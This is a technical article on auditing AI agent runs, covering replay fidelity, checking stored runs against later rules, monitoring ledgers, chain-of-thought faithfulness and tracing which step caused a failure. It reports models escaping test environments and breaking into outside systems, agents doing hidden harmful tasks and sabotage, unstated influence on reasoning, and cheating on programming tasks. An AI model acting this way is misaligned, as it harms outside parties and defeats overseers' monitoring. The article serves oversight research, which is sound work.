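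Recording added a median of 23 microseconds per boundary, or 0.008% of a model call that takes 300 milliseconds. When Chawla and Koul timed a real model on a laptop, calls averaged 3,136 milliseconds with recording and 3,045 without, a difference well within the normal variation.

To measure how sensitive the tests were, they made 192 *mutants* of the corrected tools, each with one small change, such as a different number or ">" replaced by "≥". A test "kills" a mutant if it gives a different verdict on the mutant than on the unaltered tool. The cut-point tests killed 51 mutants, and the tests that took every output from the record killed none.

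No test based on these recordings could have killed 110 of the 141 surviving mutants. Some of those mutants changed code that the recorded input never reaches, and others changed the check without changing its decision on that input. Suppose the trade cap is $10,000 and a mutant raises it to $100,000. The recorded order is worth $190,000, so both versions block it and the test passes either way. But the mutant would let through a mistaken order for $50,000. The other 31 survivors still blocked the action but changed details that the assertion doesn't check, such as a status label. If the 110 are excluded, the tests killed 51 of 82 mutants, or 62%.

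No surviving mutant would have allowed the recorded unsafe action, so the tests guard against a repeat of the same incident. To guard against similar incidents, a team needs recordings with other amounts, or ordinary tests with values just above and below the cap. The other method's tests never run the tool, so they can't detect a change to it, which makes the comparison with them less impressive. Ordinary tests that call the tool directly with the recorded arguments would have been a stronger baseline.

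### Replaying 71 failed runs in AppWorld

Chronicle's tests check one recorded action at a time. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, examined longer runs, in which each action changes databases that later actions read. AppWorld contains simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, and an agent uses them by writing short programs. Liu and Lu took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 runs by an agent based on a 2024 version of GPT-4o. They reran the recorded programs, unchanged, on live apps in a fresh copy of AppWorld, without calling the model again.

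They replayed each run twice under each of two settings, for a total of 284 attempts. Under the first, the *declared settings*, the random-number generator started from the seed 123. The seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, and each use moves the program one place along it. Under the second setting, the software also returned to the start of the sequence before each of the agent's interactions with the apps.

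Liu and Lu counted a case as a faithful replay only if both attempts matched the archive's printed text, database changes, and result from AppWorld's automatic grader. With the declared settings, 42 of the 71 cases passed. Resetting the generator raised this to 68.

Most of the 26-run gap between the declared settings and the resets came from logins. When an agent logs in to an app, AppWorld issues a credential with a randomly chosen expiry time. If the replay is at a different point in the random sequence than the original run was, the credential differs, and so does any text in which the agent's program prints it. This accounted for 25 of the 29 failures under the declared settings. Of the 30 runs with at least two logins, 1 passed under the declared settings and 27 passed with the resets. The other 41 runs all passed under both.

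Liu and Lu then let those 25 replays continue to the end. In 24, the databases and the grader's result matched the archive, and the other didn't finish within the time limit. In the remaining four failures, the printed text and the grader's result matched, but the phone app's database didn't. The differences included password reset codes.

The size of the gap therefore depends on what has to match:

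| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset each time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, databases and grader's result | 42 | 68 | 26 |
| Databases and grader's result | 66 | 70 | 4 |
| Grader's result only | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Someone who only wants to know how a run ended could reasonably ignore differences in the printed credentials. Ignoring them would be risky in a replay with a live model, because the model would read the credentials and might respond to them. The grader's result is too coarse for most investigations. It checks the task's requirements, and two runs can fail in the same way while leaving different data behind.

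The timing of the comparison also matters. When Liu and Lu exported the databases after the grader had run, the number of admitted cases fell from 42 to 35 and from 68 to 58. The agent's data had not changed, but the grader had redirected the export function to a different set of databases.

### Hidden state after a successful replay

Two replays can both pass all three checks and still differ. One of the 71 runs, with 20 logins, passed under both settings, and the database rows also matched. Liu and Lu then added the same new password reset request to both replays. Both returned the same visible response but saved different reset codes, because the random number generator had reached a different point in each replay. The codes matched when Liu and Lu set the generator to the same point before the request.

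The login credentials caused a more serious difference. The 20 logins produced 20 different credentials under the declared settings, but the same one every time with the resets. Liu and Lu added a program that logged out with the latest credential and then used the first one to read data and write to a playlist. In the replay with 20 credentials, the first was still valid and the write succeeded. In the other replay, the logout had cancelled the only credential, so AppWorld refused both requests.

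The database comparison didn't include the cancelled credentials because they were in a list outside the databases. This wouldn't matter to someone who only inspects the finished run, but it matters to a developer who adds new steps to the end of a replay, since the outcome may depend on how the software rebuilt the run.

The study covers an old version of AppWorld and one agent design, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. The reset setting matched the archive better, but Liu and Lu don't claim that the original software worked that way. They found no differences in a smaller check of 12 runs from a different test suite.

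### Testing a restored copy against the original

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar fault in saved snapshots, which are also the basis of LangGraph's checkpoints. In a test environment where tools sometimes fail at random, they replaced the model with a fixed set of rules, saved the environment at 24 points and restored each snapshot. The hashes matched exactly, but the restored runs diverged from the originals in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots didn't include the current position in the random sequence that determined the failures. Once they saved that position as well, all 24 runs matched at both rates.

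Comparing restored copies with one another would not have revealed the fault. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed, because they all restarted at the same wrong place. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore ask researchers to compare a restored run with a separately executed original and to report how often the two agree, a figure they call a *replay certificate*. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) proposes a similar measure, the share of actions that match on replay.

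Comparing only the final results would also have missed the fault. These results matched in every case because the rules retried a failed tool until it worked. If the refund system did the same, the original run and the replay could both end with $42 paid even though one needed three attempts.

### The claim each kind of replay supports

The methods differ in what they take from the record and what they run again, and this determines what a result can show about the refund:

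| Method | From the record | Runs again | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | All model and tool outputs | The harness's code | Given these outputs, the harness takes these steps |
| Cut-point replay | The outputs the developer chooses | The changed code | This change would have blocked the $1,875 refund |
| Replay of recorded actions, as in AppWorld | The model's actions | The tools and databases | These actions lead to this result, in the respects compared |
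| Controlled replay | The data or tool responses | The model and the harness | With the same data, the agent behaves this way in a certain share of attempts |
| Live rerun | Only the original request | Everything | The agent, as it is today, behaves this way in a certain share of attempts |

Only the last two can provide any evidence of how often the agent mistakes an order number for an amount, and they need many attempts. If the mistake occurs in 1 of every 50 runs, the shop needs 149 independent reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

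The first three methods give accurate results only if the record is accurate. *Proof of Execution* (2026) defines replay fidelity as internal consistency with the recorded context and makes no claim about the outside world at the time of the replay. If someone had changed the recorded amount from $1,875 to $42, a full replay would run without errors and show the refund as correct.

Names for these methods aren't standard, so an investigator should ask which parts ran again. In *NovaFabric* (2026), a September paper, "exact" mode reruns the agent with the same model weights, software and data. In the October paper on the same tool, "exact" mode runs nothing and only reports whether the record meets the conditions for an exact rerun. The September version also saves each replay as a new record linked to the original run. The refund agent's shop should do the same, so that nobody mistakes a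 test for a second refund.

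## Checking stored runs against rules written later

An organisation may also need to check past runs against a rule written after they took place, or against a limit that nobody checked at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a search. Just after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 stored runs to see whether its own models had ever reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had broken into an outside organisation's systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed.

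The refund agent's shop could face a smaller version of this task. After the $1,875 proposal, it might adopt a rule that no refund may exceed the order's price, then need to check which earlier refunds broke that rule.

### What a new rule does to an old verdict

*VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for controlling company agents, ties each replay of an old decision to the hash of the policy in force when the decision was made, and each new evaluation to the current policy. It also records when a rule takes effect, because a law may be public before it applies.

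The shop can preview a proposed rule by running old cases through it. *VeriWeave Govern* calls the result a "decision diff", a list of the cases that the rule would newly allow, send for review or deny. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) proposes something similar for a whole history of events, and would also list events that no policy covered. Such lists show what the rule would have decided, but not what the agent would have done next. If the rule had blocked a refund, the agent might have proposed a smaller one, and the record can't show whether it would have.

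A new rule may also need a field that the old records lack, in which case Nian and colleagues count the result as undecidable. If last year's trails contain refund amounts but not order prices, the shop shouldn't count those refunds as compliant.

A new rule can also make an old approval insufficient. *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?* (2026) describes a synthetic case in which a limit kept the same value but became unresolved because its approval depended on the previous policy. Similarly, if the shop starts requiring two reviewers for any refund that the agent first got wrong, $42 is still the right refund for Dana, but Okafor's approval alone is no longer enough.

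The same study tested Make, a tool that reruns steps when their inputs change, on 24 scenarios. Make delivered correct and properly supported results in 18 scenarios when the policy was a listed input, but in 14 when it was not, failing on all four ordinary policy edits. Storing a policy version with each verdict therefore also lets software find the verdicts that need another look.

### Rules that no single step breaks

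A new rule may concern a whole run. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase without approval and $250 per day. If it makes three $90 purchases in one day, each is within the first limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit.

Improving a check that reads only one purchase wouldn't let it enforce the daily limit. One $90 purchase in a day stays within the limit and three break it, but the last purchase looks the same in both cases. A check that reads only that purchase must therefore give the same verdict on both days.

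Timing can have the same effect. In another example from the same paper, an insurer requires a manager to review any account with more than $250,000 of past losses. The check runs when the file shows $210,000 and correctly lets the account through. A later document adds $75,000 in losses, but nobody repeats the check, and the insurer sends an automatic quote. The insurer could move the check to the end, but the check would then depend on totals from earlier steps, which makes it a check on the whole run.

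The hardest example involves judgement. An account with three or more serious exceptions must go to a senior person, and the first step finds four. Later components remove three of them by matching up two addresses, marking a loss as a duplicate, and dismissing a difference in floor area as immaterial. The routing component then receives only one exception and doesn't escalate the account. Only the order in which the components ran determines which removal took the count below three.

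Kurady and colleagues recommend recounting from the original evidence. That works well for sums of money, but here someone has to decide again whether the floor area mattered. They acknowledge that a language model doing the recount may repeat the first model's judgement. Their examples are constructed and they report no experiment, so it isn't clear how often such violations happen.

Some rules also depend on facts outside the run. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions that look proper given everything the agent could see but break a company policy because of a hidden fact, such as an attribute of the person involved or something from earlier in the session. A daily limit that covers several runs has a similar problem. If one customer has two accounts and the trail doesn't link them, the total will be wrong.

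### Writing a ledger once

An organisation can apply a whole-run rule written in plain language by having a language model reread every transcript, but this is expensive because each new rule requires another full reading. Nagarajan and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, tested a cheaper method. One model, the writer, reads each transcript once and produces a *ledger*, a short factual account of the agent's actions and their results. The writer is given no policy and is instructed not to judge the run. A second model, the reader, then checks the run against each new policy. It receives the policy and the ledger, but not the transcript, and returns a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

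In the main tests, the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, an open model, served as both writer and reader. A chronological prose ledger with a target length of about 1,100 tokens worked better than the other format, which had seven fixed sections.

The 900 runs came in equal numbers from three test suites. In half of the SHADE-Arena runs, the agent had completed a hidden harmful task alongside its assigned one. The τ-bench runs cover customer service for an airline and a shop, and the τ²-bench runs cover telephone support, where the customer also operates some tools. There were four types of policy:

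| Type | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | Whether the record keeps a single action | No completed purchase, with a list of the tools that count |
| Paraphrased | Whether the reader copes without tool names | The same rule in everyday words |
| Compositional | Whether the reader can combine facts | No email to an address that the user didn't mention |
| Contrastive pair | Whether the reader follows the exact wording | A spending limit one cent above the largest purchase, then one cent below it |

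Scripts computed the correct verdicts for these policies from the tool logs, so the labels didn't depend on a model's judgment. The rules were still hard to define precisely. One τ-bench policy banned flights from airports the user hadn't named, and the script counted JFK as unnamed when the user had said "New York". Nagarajan and colleagues dropped that policy and another ambiguous one. A team that writes a rule for old runs will have the same difficulty defining it.

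### Ledgers against full transcripts

The results are AUC scores, which give the probability that a run that broke the policy gets a higher suspicion score than one that didn't. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An asterisk marks the four sets on which the ledger reader was significantly better than the same model reading the transcript. The last column gives the AUC for the 12B model reading a list of tool calls that a script extracted.

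| Policies | Ledger, 12B reader | Transcript, 12B reader | Transcript, 31B reader | Extracted list, 12B reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, atomic | .882 | .881 | .923 | .802 |
| SHADE-Arena, paraphrased | .891 | .836 | .898 | .800 |
| SHADE-Arena, compositional | .777* | .706 | .713 | .624 |
| τ-bench, atomic | .938* | .830 | .929 | .963 |
| τ-bench, paraphrased | .920* | .769 | .829 | .932 |
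| τ-bench, compositional | .825 | .823 | .905 | .496 |
| τ²-bench, atomic | .979 | .971 | .992 | .994 |
| τ²-bench, paraphrased | .966* | .816 | .969 | .980 |

The ledger and the transcript did not differ significantly on the other four sets, which doesn't prove that they are equally good. The 12B ledger reader also scored higher than the 31B model on SHADE-Arena's compositional policies (.777 to .713), but lower on τ-bench's, which involve counting orders and adding up amounts.

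Most of the gain on SHADE-Arena's compositional policies comes from the rule about unmentioned email addresses. Of the 93 runs that broke it, the ledger reader missed 20 and the 31B model missed 69. The 12B model missed only 6 when it read the transcripts, but it also wrongly flagged 198 of the 207 runs that complied. The spending rule in the same set is weak evidence because 28 of the 31 runs that used a payment tool broke it, so a reader could score well just by flagging every run that used one.

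The ledger seems to help mainly by sparing a small model a long search. When the 12B model first had to list the relevant actions in the transcript, its disadvantage was no longer significant. Adding the full action log to the ledger lowered the score on SHADE-Arena's compositional policies from .777 to .691. Nagarajan and colleagues didn't test the largest current models as readers in these comparisons, and such models may have less trouble with long transcripts.

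The ledger reader had mixed results on the contrastive pairs. When a small edit reversed the correct verdict, it got both versions right in 88% of pairs, compared with 60% for the 12B model with transcripts and 92% for the 31B model. When the edit should not have changed the verdict, the ledger reader got both right in 74% of pairs, compared with 86% for the 12B model with transcripts.

### When a ledger pays for itself

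Writing the ledger has a cost, so the method saves tokens only after a certain number of checks. If W is the cost of writing a ledger, T the cost of checking one policy against the transcript, and L the cost of checking it against the ledger, the ledger is cheaper when the number of checks k satisfies:

k > W / (T − L)

On SHADE-Arena, the writer reads 29,966 tokens and produces 1,894, so W is 31,860. Each check takes about 30,050 tokens without the ledger (T) and about 2,100 with it (L). The totals are equal at 31,860 / 27,950, or 1.14 checks, so the ledger uses fewer tokens from the second check on. Eight checks take 48,800 tokens with the ledger and 240,400 without it, about five times as many.

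Savings are smaller for shorter transcripts. τ-bench also breaks even at two checks, but τ²-bench needs three. Providers often charge more for tokens that a model produces than for tokens it reads. If each produced token counts as four read tokens, the break-even points rise to three checks for τ-bench and five for τ²-bench.

These figures are for rules that arrive one at a time. A team that already has ten rules can put them all in one request with the transcript. In a separate test with ten rules, this brought the cost and accuracy of rereading close to those of the ledger.

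### What ledgers leave out

Ledgers did badly when the evidence was in long tool outputs. In 159 runs where agents worked with files and commands on a computer, the ledger reader scored .770 at detecting sabotage, against .896 for the same model with transcripts. Nagarajan and colleagues examined twenty attacks that a reader of the fixed-section ledgers missed. The ledger lacked the evidence, such as a falsified salary, in eight of them, and the reader overlooked evidence that was in the ledger in another six.

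Rules about the content of messages caused similar trouble. On two such policies, including one against sending a person's private information to anyone else, the ledger reader averaged .559 and the transcript reader .685. A ledger can leave out what a message said. For example, it might accurately record that the agent emailed Dana about a refund, but that isn't enough to check a later rule against false promises.

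Many ledgers also did not record who acted. In 14 compliant τ²-bench runs, the customer switched on international roaming, but the ledger recorded only the change and not who made it. The reader wrongly blamed the agent in 12 of these runs under one wording of the roaming rule and in all 14 under the other. It made at most one such mistake among the other 247 compliant runs.

The ledgers also recorded repeated actions poorly, especially the fixed-section ledgers. One of these reduced ten purchases to a single line and lost the amount needed to check a spending rule. Of 611 actions that had a recipient, amount or file name, the prose ledgers kept that detail with its action for 71% and the fixed-section ledgers for 30%.

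### When a script is enough

If the logs contain the arguments of each tool call, a simple script can do better than a ledger on rules about single actions. The script in the study listed each call with the addresses, amounts and similar details it found. It scored highest on τ-bench's atomic policies, but the comparison favoured it because half of the transcripts given to the ledger writer omitted the calls. On τ²-bench, where the ledger writer's transcripts included the calls, the script still beat the ledger, by less than .02. Seven checks on τ-bench used about 3,100 tokens with the script, compared with 13,700 with a ledger.

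The script did no better than guessing on τ-bench's compositional policies. Its list also omits the user's messages, so a reader can't tell from it whether the user mentioned an address.

Code can check the shop's rule that a refund must not exceed the order price, without a model. For a rule such as "the agent must not discourage a customer from claiming a refund", a person or a model has to read the emails.

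### Keep the originals

A ledger is good for finding runs worth reading, but it can't replace the full transcripts. Any fact it omits will be unavailable to every later check that relies on it, including checks against rules not yet written. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore advise organisations to keep the raw transcripts and have a person read them before any serious decision. The shop should also read a random sample of the runs that the ledger reader cleared, because any violations it missed would otherwise go unnoticed.

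Summaries of summaries are riskier still. In an example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurance file starts with five facts that together call for a referral, including a large loss "under investigation". Three steps each condense the file, and one of them keeps the amount of the loss but drops the words "under investigation". The underwriter receives one of the five facts and approves the account. Because every summary was faithful to the one before it, finding the problem requires going back to the original submission rather than comparing neighbouring versions.

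For the refund email, the originals include the $1,875 draft, the arguments of both tool calls and the order data as the agent read it. Each ledger entry should include the identifiers of the records it summarises so that readers can find them directly. Ledgers also contain names and addresses, so they need the same access controls as the transcripts and are subject to the same limits on keeping personal data.

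Anthropic's first search shows why a clean result isn't final. It used AI agents to search the transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed those runs in August while collecting transcripts for an outside reviewer, and found a fourth incident among them, from January. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more incidents. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost the January run months before anyone knew to look for it.

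## Whether the record shows why the agent acted

A search of stored runs can find the $1,875 refund proposal, but the shop will also want to know why the agent made it. "Why" can mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | A possible answer for the refund | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What reason did the model state? | "The customer is owed $1,875" | The reasoning text in the transcript |
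| What changed its choice? | The order number looked like an amount | Reruns from the same point with a different order number |
| What disposed it to choose this way? | Training left it prone to copy a prominent number | Many runs on varied orders, and a comparison of the model before and after training |

An ordinary audit trail contains evidence on only the first question, and that evidence is often incomplete.

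### Testing stated reasons with planted hints

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer or call a tool. The reasoning is *faithful* if it includes the factors that influenced the model's choice. Researchers can't observe those factors directly, so they introduce one and check whether it appears in the reasoning.

Chen and colleagues used this method on two models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on more models, in four steps:

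1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the hint counts as an influence.
4. For those cases only, another language model judges whether the reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint.

Young reports that Chen and colleagues found an acknowledgement in only 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 when the model had changed its answer to match a hint. Young tested 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), which changed their answers to match a hint 10,276 times. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by hint, from 35.5% when the hint claimed that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation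 to 79.4% when the hint came from an illicitly obtained answer key.

These percentages depend on how they are measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the judge may have applied a broader definition. The judging method alone can make a large difference. For Qwen3.5-27B, one method gave 68.3% and another, which relied partly on keywords, gave 98.9%. The shop therefore can't apply a percentage from one of these studies to its own agent.

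The final answer is much less informative than the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A trail that stores only the agent's messages would lose most of these acknowledgements. Some providers return only a summary of the reasoning, and the summary may leave out the acknowledgements too. The shop should label such text as a summary, so that an investigator doesn't assume that something missing from it was also missing from the original reasoning.

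### Influences that arrive through tools

In those experiments, the hint was part of the question, whereas an agent reads much of its information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues ...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared cues in the user's message with cues in tool results on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, a user asks about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the same text revealing the user's political leanings appears in one place or the other. Some cues describe the preference directly, and others are raw emails or notes from which the model has to infer it.

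This study applies a stricter test than whether the reasoning mentions the cue: it must include a statement that the model decided to tailor its answer to the user's preference. For all 15 models, the reasoning included such a statement less often when the cue came from a tool, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. These statements were also less common when models were given raw material than when they were given an outright description.

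Instructing models to name every source and explain how it shaped the answer didn't reliably help. The two routes differed in how often answers followed the preference without saying so. The instruction narrowed this gap on seven models and widened it on four. On some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because more answers silently followed cues in the user's message.

Gema and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 Luna read the transcripts and score how much each answer was tailored. It ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time. Access to the reasoning improved its ranking slightly when the cue was in the user's message, but made no clear difference when the cue came from a tool. The study didn't test closed models for tailoring. The experimenters also wrote the tool calls, so an agent that chose its own searches might behave differently.

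For the refund, this means that a factor's absence from the reasoning is poor evidence that it had no effect. If the order system had returned a misleading note, the model could have followed it without mentioning it. A stated reason is more useful because an investigator can check it against other records. If the reasoning contains "the order total is 1875", the order system's reply of $42.00 shows that the statement is false, and the investigator can start from that error.

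### When the task requires written reasoning

Emmons and colleagues replied in 2025 that the hint experiments use the wrong kind of task. A model can often answer those questions without writing any reasoning, so the text may be a justification for a choice it has already made. If a task is too hard to solve without written reasoning, they argue, the model has to reason in the text, and a reader can monitor it. Baker and colleagues had earlier found that monitors reading the reasoning reliably caught frontier models cheating on programming tasks, which gives this view some support.

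Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested the argument with medical diagnosis. In one task, a model chose among ten thyroid conditions using facts about a patient. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning. They then sampled many answers with one fact in the prompt and many without it, and calculated:

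R = (p_with − p_without) / p_with

Here, p is the share of answers that are correct, and R is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that the fact influenced. If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, R is 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%.

For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either fact openly. To test whether the model reasoned without the fact and applied it only at the end, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning written without the fact and added the fact just as the model settled on an answer. This reproduced only about 7% of the effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore came through the reasoning, although the text didn't show it.

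The result weakens the reply by Emmons and colleagues but doesn't refute it, because the largest model tested had 31 billion parameters and the tasks were harmless. Bürger and colleagues also expect reasoning to become informative when a model has to work on the factor in question for many consecutive steps. If the refund agent had to add up twelve partial refunds, the arithmetic would probably appear in its reasoning text. Copying the wrong number requires no intermediate steps, so the text may contain nothing about it.

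### Changing one thing and running forward

The shop can experiment on the run to find out what changed the agent's choice. *Causal Agent Replay* describes a tool that restores the exact state before one step, changes something, and lets the agent continue from there many times. A model's choices vary, so the tool compares how often the runs end badly instead of comparing two single runs.

The simplest change is to *resample* a step, which means asking the same model to make the same decision again. For a run that ended badly, the effect of step k is:

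Effect(k) = 1 − P(bad | do(resample k))

The 1 represents the original bad outcome, and "do" means that the experimenter intervened at that step. Suppose the refund agent first requests the order lookup, then drafts the email with an amount, and then copies the amount into the refund call. The shop resamples each step 100 times, using simulated payment and mail systems, and counts a run as bad if the agent proposes more than $42. These are invented results:

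| Step resampled | Bad runs out of 100 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup request | 20 | 0.80 |
| Draft | 20 | 0.80 |
| Refund call | 100 | 0.00 |

The refund call would move the money, but repeating it changes nothing because the wrong amount is already in the draft. The lookup request appears to matter as much as the draft, but only because the agent also writes a new draft in each of those runs. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore uses a *point-of-commitment rule*, which selects the latest step whose effect is clearly above zero after allowing for sampling error, in this case the draft. With 20 bad runs out of 100, the 95% interval for the draft's effect is about 0.71 to 0.87.

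Resampling locates the decision but doesn't show what influenced it. For that, the tool can force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the agent's earlier messages, or switch to another model. The effect is then the difference between two rates:

Effect = P(bad | original input) − P(bad | changed input)

The shop could restore the state just before the draft and replace "1875" with "KDTV" wherever it appears as the order number. If 20 of 100 drafts are wrong with the original number and 1 of 100 with the letters, the effect is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, which would be good evidence that the order number contributes to the mistake. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want every claim that an agent acted *because of* something in its history to rest on such a test, which keeps the agent and the restored state the same and changes only the part of the history that the explanation names.

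A replay test needs a comparison group. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a proposed diagnosis by replacing one action in a failed run and continuing the run several times. As a placebo, it also continues the run several times from the agent's original action. Suppose a developer blames the lookup request, substitutes a more detailed one, and sees 80 of 100 runs succeed. If 80 of 100 placebo runs with the original request also succeed, the improvement came from regenerating the later steps, not from the added detail.

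### Two steps that fail together

Testing one step at a time can mislead when a failure requires two mistakes. Suppose the shop adds a second model to review drafts, and a wrong refund goes out only if the first model writes $1,875 and the second approves it. If the experimenter tests each mistake while keeping the other in place, each seems fully responsible, so the two effects can add up to nearly 2. If the experimenter resamples the other step each time, both can look almost irrelevant.

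*Causal Agent Replay* divides the effect among the steps using Shapley values, a method from game theory. It adds the original steps back one at a time, in different orders, and averages how much each raises the chance of failure.

Suppose a run fails only if both of its two steps go wrong, and each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the experimenter resamples it. With both resampled, the failure rate is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Restoring one original mistake raises the rate to 0.30, an increase of 0.21. Restoring the other raises it to 1, an increase of 0.70. Either mistake could be restored first, so each step's share of the blame is the average of 0.21 and 0.70, which is 0.455. The two shares add up to 0.91, the full rise from 0.09 to 1.

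The paper tested the method on an artificial system with this structure and a third, irrelevant step. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two real causes and about zero for the irrelevant step. The estimated total was 0.909, and the exact value was 0.91. In another artificial system with three steps, the point-of-commitment rule correctly selected the middle one.

These tests show that the calculations work when the answer is known, but not how well they work on real agents. The paper includes a demonstration with a customer support agent, but its tools are simulated and nobody independently established the cause. The paper also reports that a local model with a fixed seed replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time, but it gives no action-match rate for hosted models.

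### How well models find the failing step

Running hundreds of continuations takes a lot of compute, so many developers instead use a language model to read the transcript and identify the step that went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The task is to find the *decisive error*, defined as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, while the best for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

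Newer methods do much better. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model first maps which later steps used the results of earlier ones, then chooses the step at fault. In one run, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in that table, and step 19 gave the answer as five films instead of six. DeFA traced the wrong count to step 16, which the human annotators had also chosen.

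*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small program on a language model's internal signals as the model reads the run. The table shows how often each method identified the exact step. In Who&When Pro, a later benchmark, the failures come from errors that researchers inserted into runs.

| Method | Runs | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Best method in 2025 | Who&When | 14.2% |
| GLM-5.2, asked once about the whole run | Who&When | 17.9% |
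| ReCast | Who&When | 41.6% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 52.7% |
| GLM-5.2, asked once about the whole run | 300 runs from Who&When Pro | 69.7% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 300 runs from Who&When Pro | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | 1,251 runs from Who&When Pro | 63.6% |
| ReCast, trained on other runs from the same benchmark | 1,251 runs from Who&When Pro | 91.4% |

The high scores on Who&When Pro should be read with some caution. In the test by Jin and colleagues, choosing a step at random was right 25.7% of the time, so the runs have few candidate steps. ReCast had also been trained on errors inserted in the same way as those in the benchmark. When it was trained on other data and tested on the original Who&When, it found the faulty step in 45.4% of runs from automatically designed systems and 33.3% of runs from a system designed by people.

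Inserted errors can also be hard to find. *VERSE* (2026), a system for improving agent harnesses, put one known fault into each of 1,354 runs. Its supervising model included the right type of fault among its candidates 98.7% of the time, but identified the exact step 36.9% of the time. On 208 failed programming runs that people had annotated, its first choice matched a marked step 22.6% of the time, compared with 9.7% for a random choice.

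A high score on Who&When means agreement with human annotators, who also found the task difficult. Three experts spent 84 hours in total on the runs and marked between 15% and 30% of their own annotations as uncertain. Their definition depends on what would have happened after a correction, but they judged this by reading the logs, without rerunning the agents. DeFA makes the same kind of judgement, so its answer is weaker evidence of cause than a rerun, though it is useful for choosing which steps to rerun first.

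The contents of the record also affect the result. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, TraceElephant, in which methods improved by up to 76.5% when they received the agents' inputs and working context as well as outputs. *TelemetrySuffBench* also distinguishes the origin of a fault from the first visible sign of it. In the refund run, the fault originates in the draft, but a trail without drafts would first show it at the refund call.

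*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out faults in the test and its environment before blaming the agent. It also advises teams to store a model's diagnosis as a proposal, separate from the finding that a human reviewer signs. Keeping the two separate lets a later reader tell whether a claim such as "the draft step caused the error" was a model's guess or a conclusion that someone had checked.

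### Cause, motive and disposition

If the wrong drafts almost disappear in the experiment with the letters, the shop will have learned that the order number affects how often the agent makes this mistake. It still won't know what the agent was trying to do, or whether "trying" is a good description of the process.

Different explanations can predict the same result in a counterfactual test. The agent may confuse order numbers with amounts, or it may be following a false note in its memory that the number in a request is the amount to refund. Removing the number would prevent the error in both cases. The shop could distinguish these two explanations by deleting the note and keeping the number, but other explanations would remain. Counterfactual tests also identify conditions that nobody would call a reason. The agent would not have proposed a refund without Dana's message, but her message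 doesn't explain why the agent chose $1,875 over $42.

An effective fix can also mislead about where a mistake began. Forcing the refund call to $42 would prevent the overpayment, even though the mistake began in the draft. *ReplayRCA* acknowledges that the intervention it credits may not address the earliest cause.

The result also describes a set of runs rather than the one under investigation. Under the formula from Bürger and colleagues, error rates of 20% with the number and 1% without it mean that the number influenced at least 95% of the wrong drafts, but the agent might still have made this particular mistake without it. Bürger and colleagues say that such experiments can't settle this for a single response, but suggest that methods for examining a model's internal workings might eventually do so.

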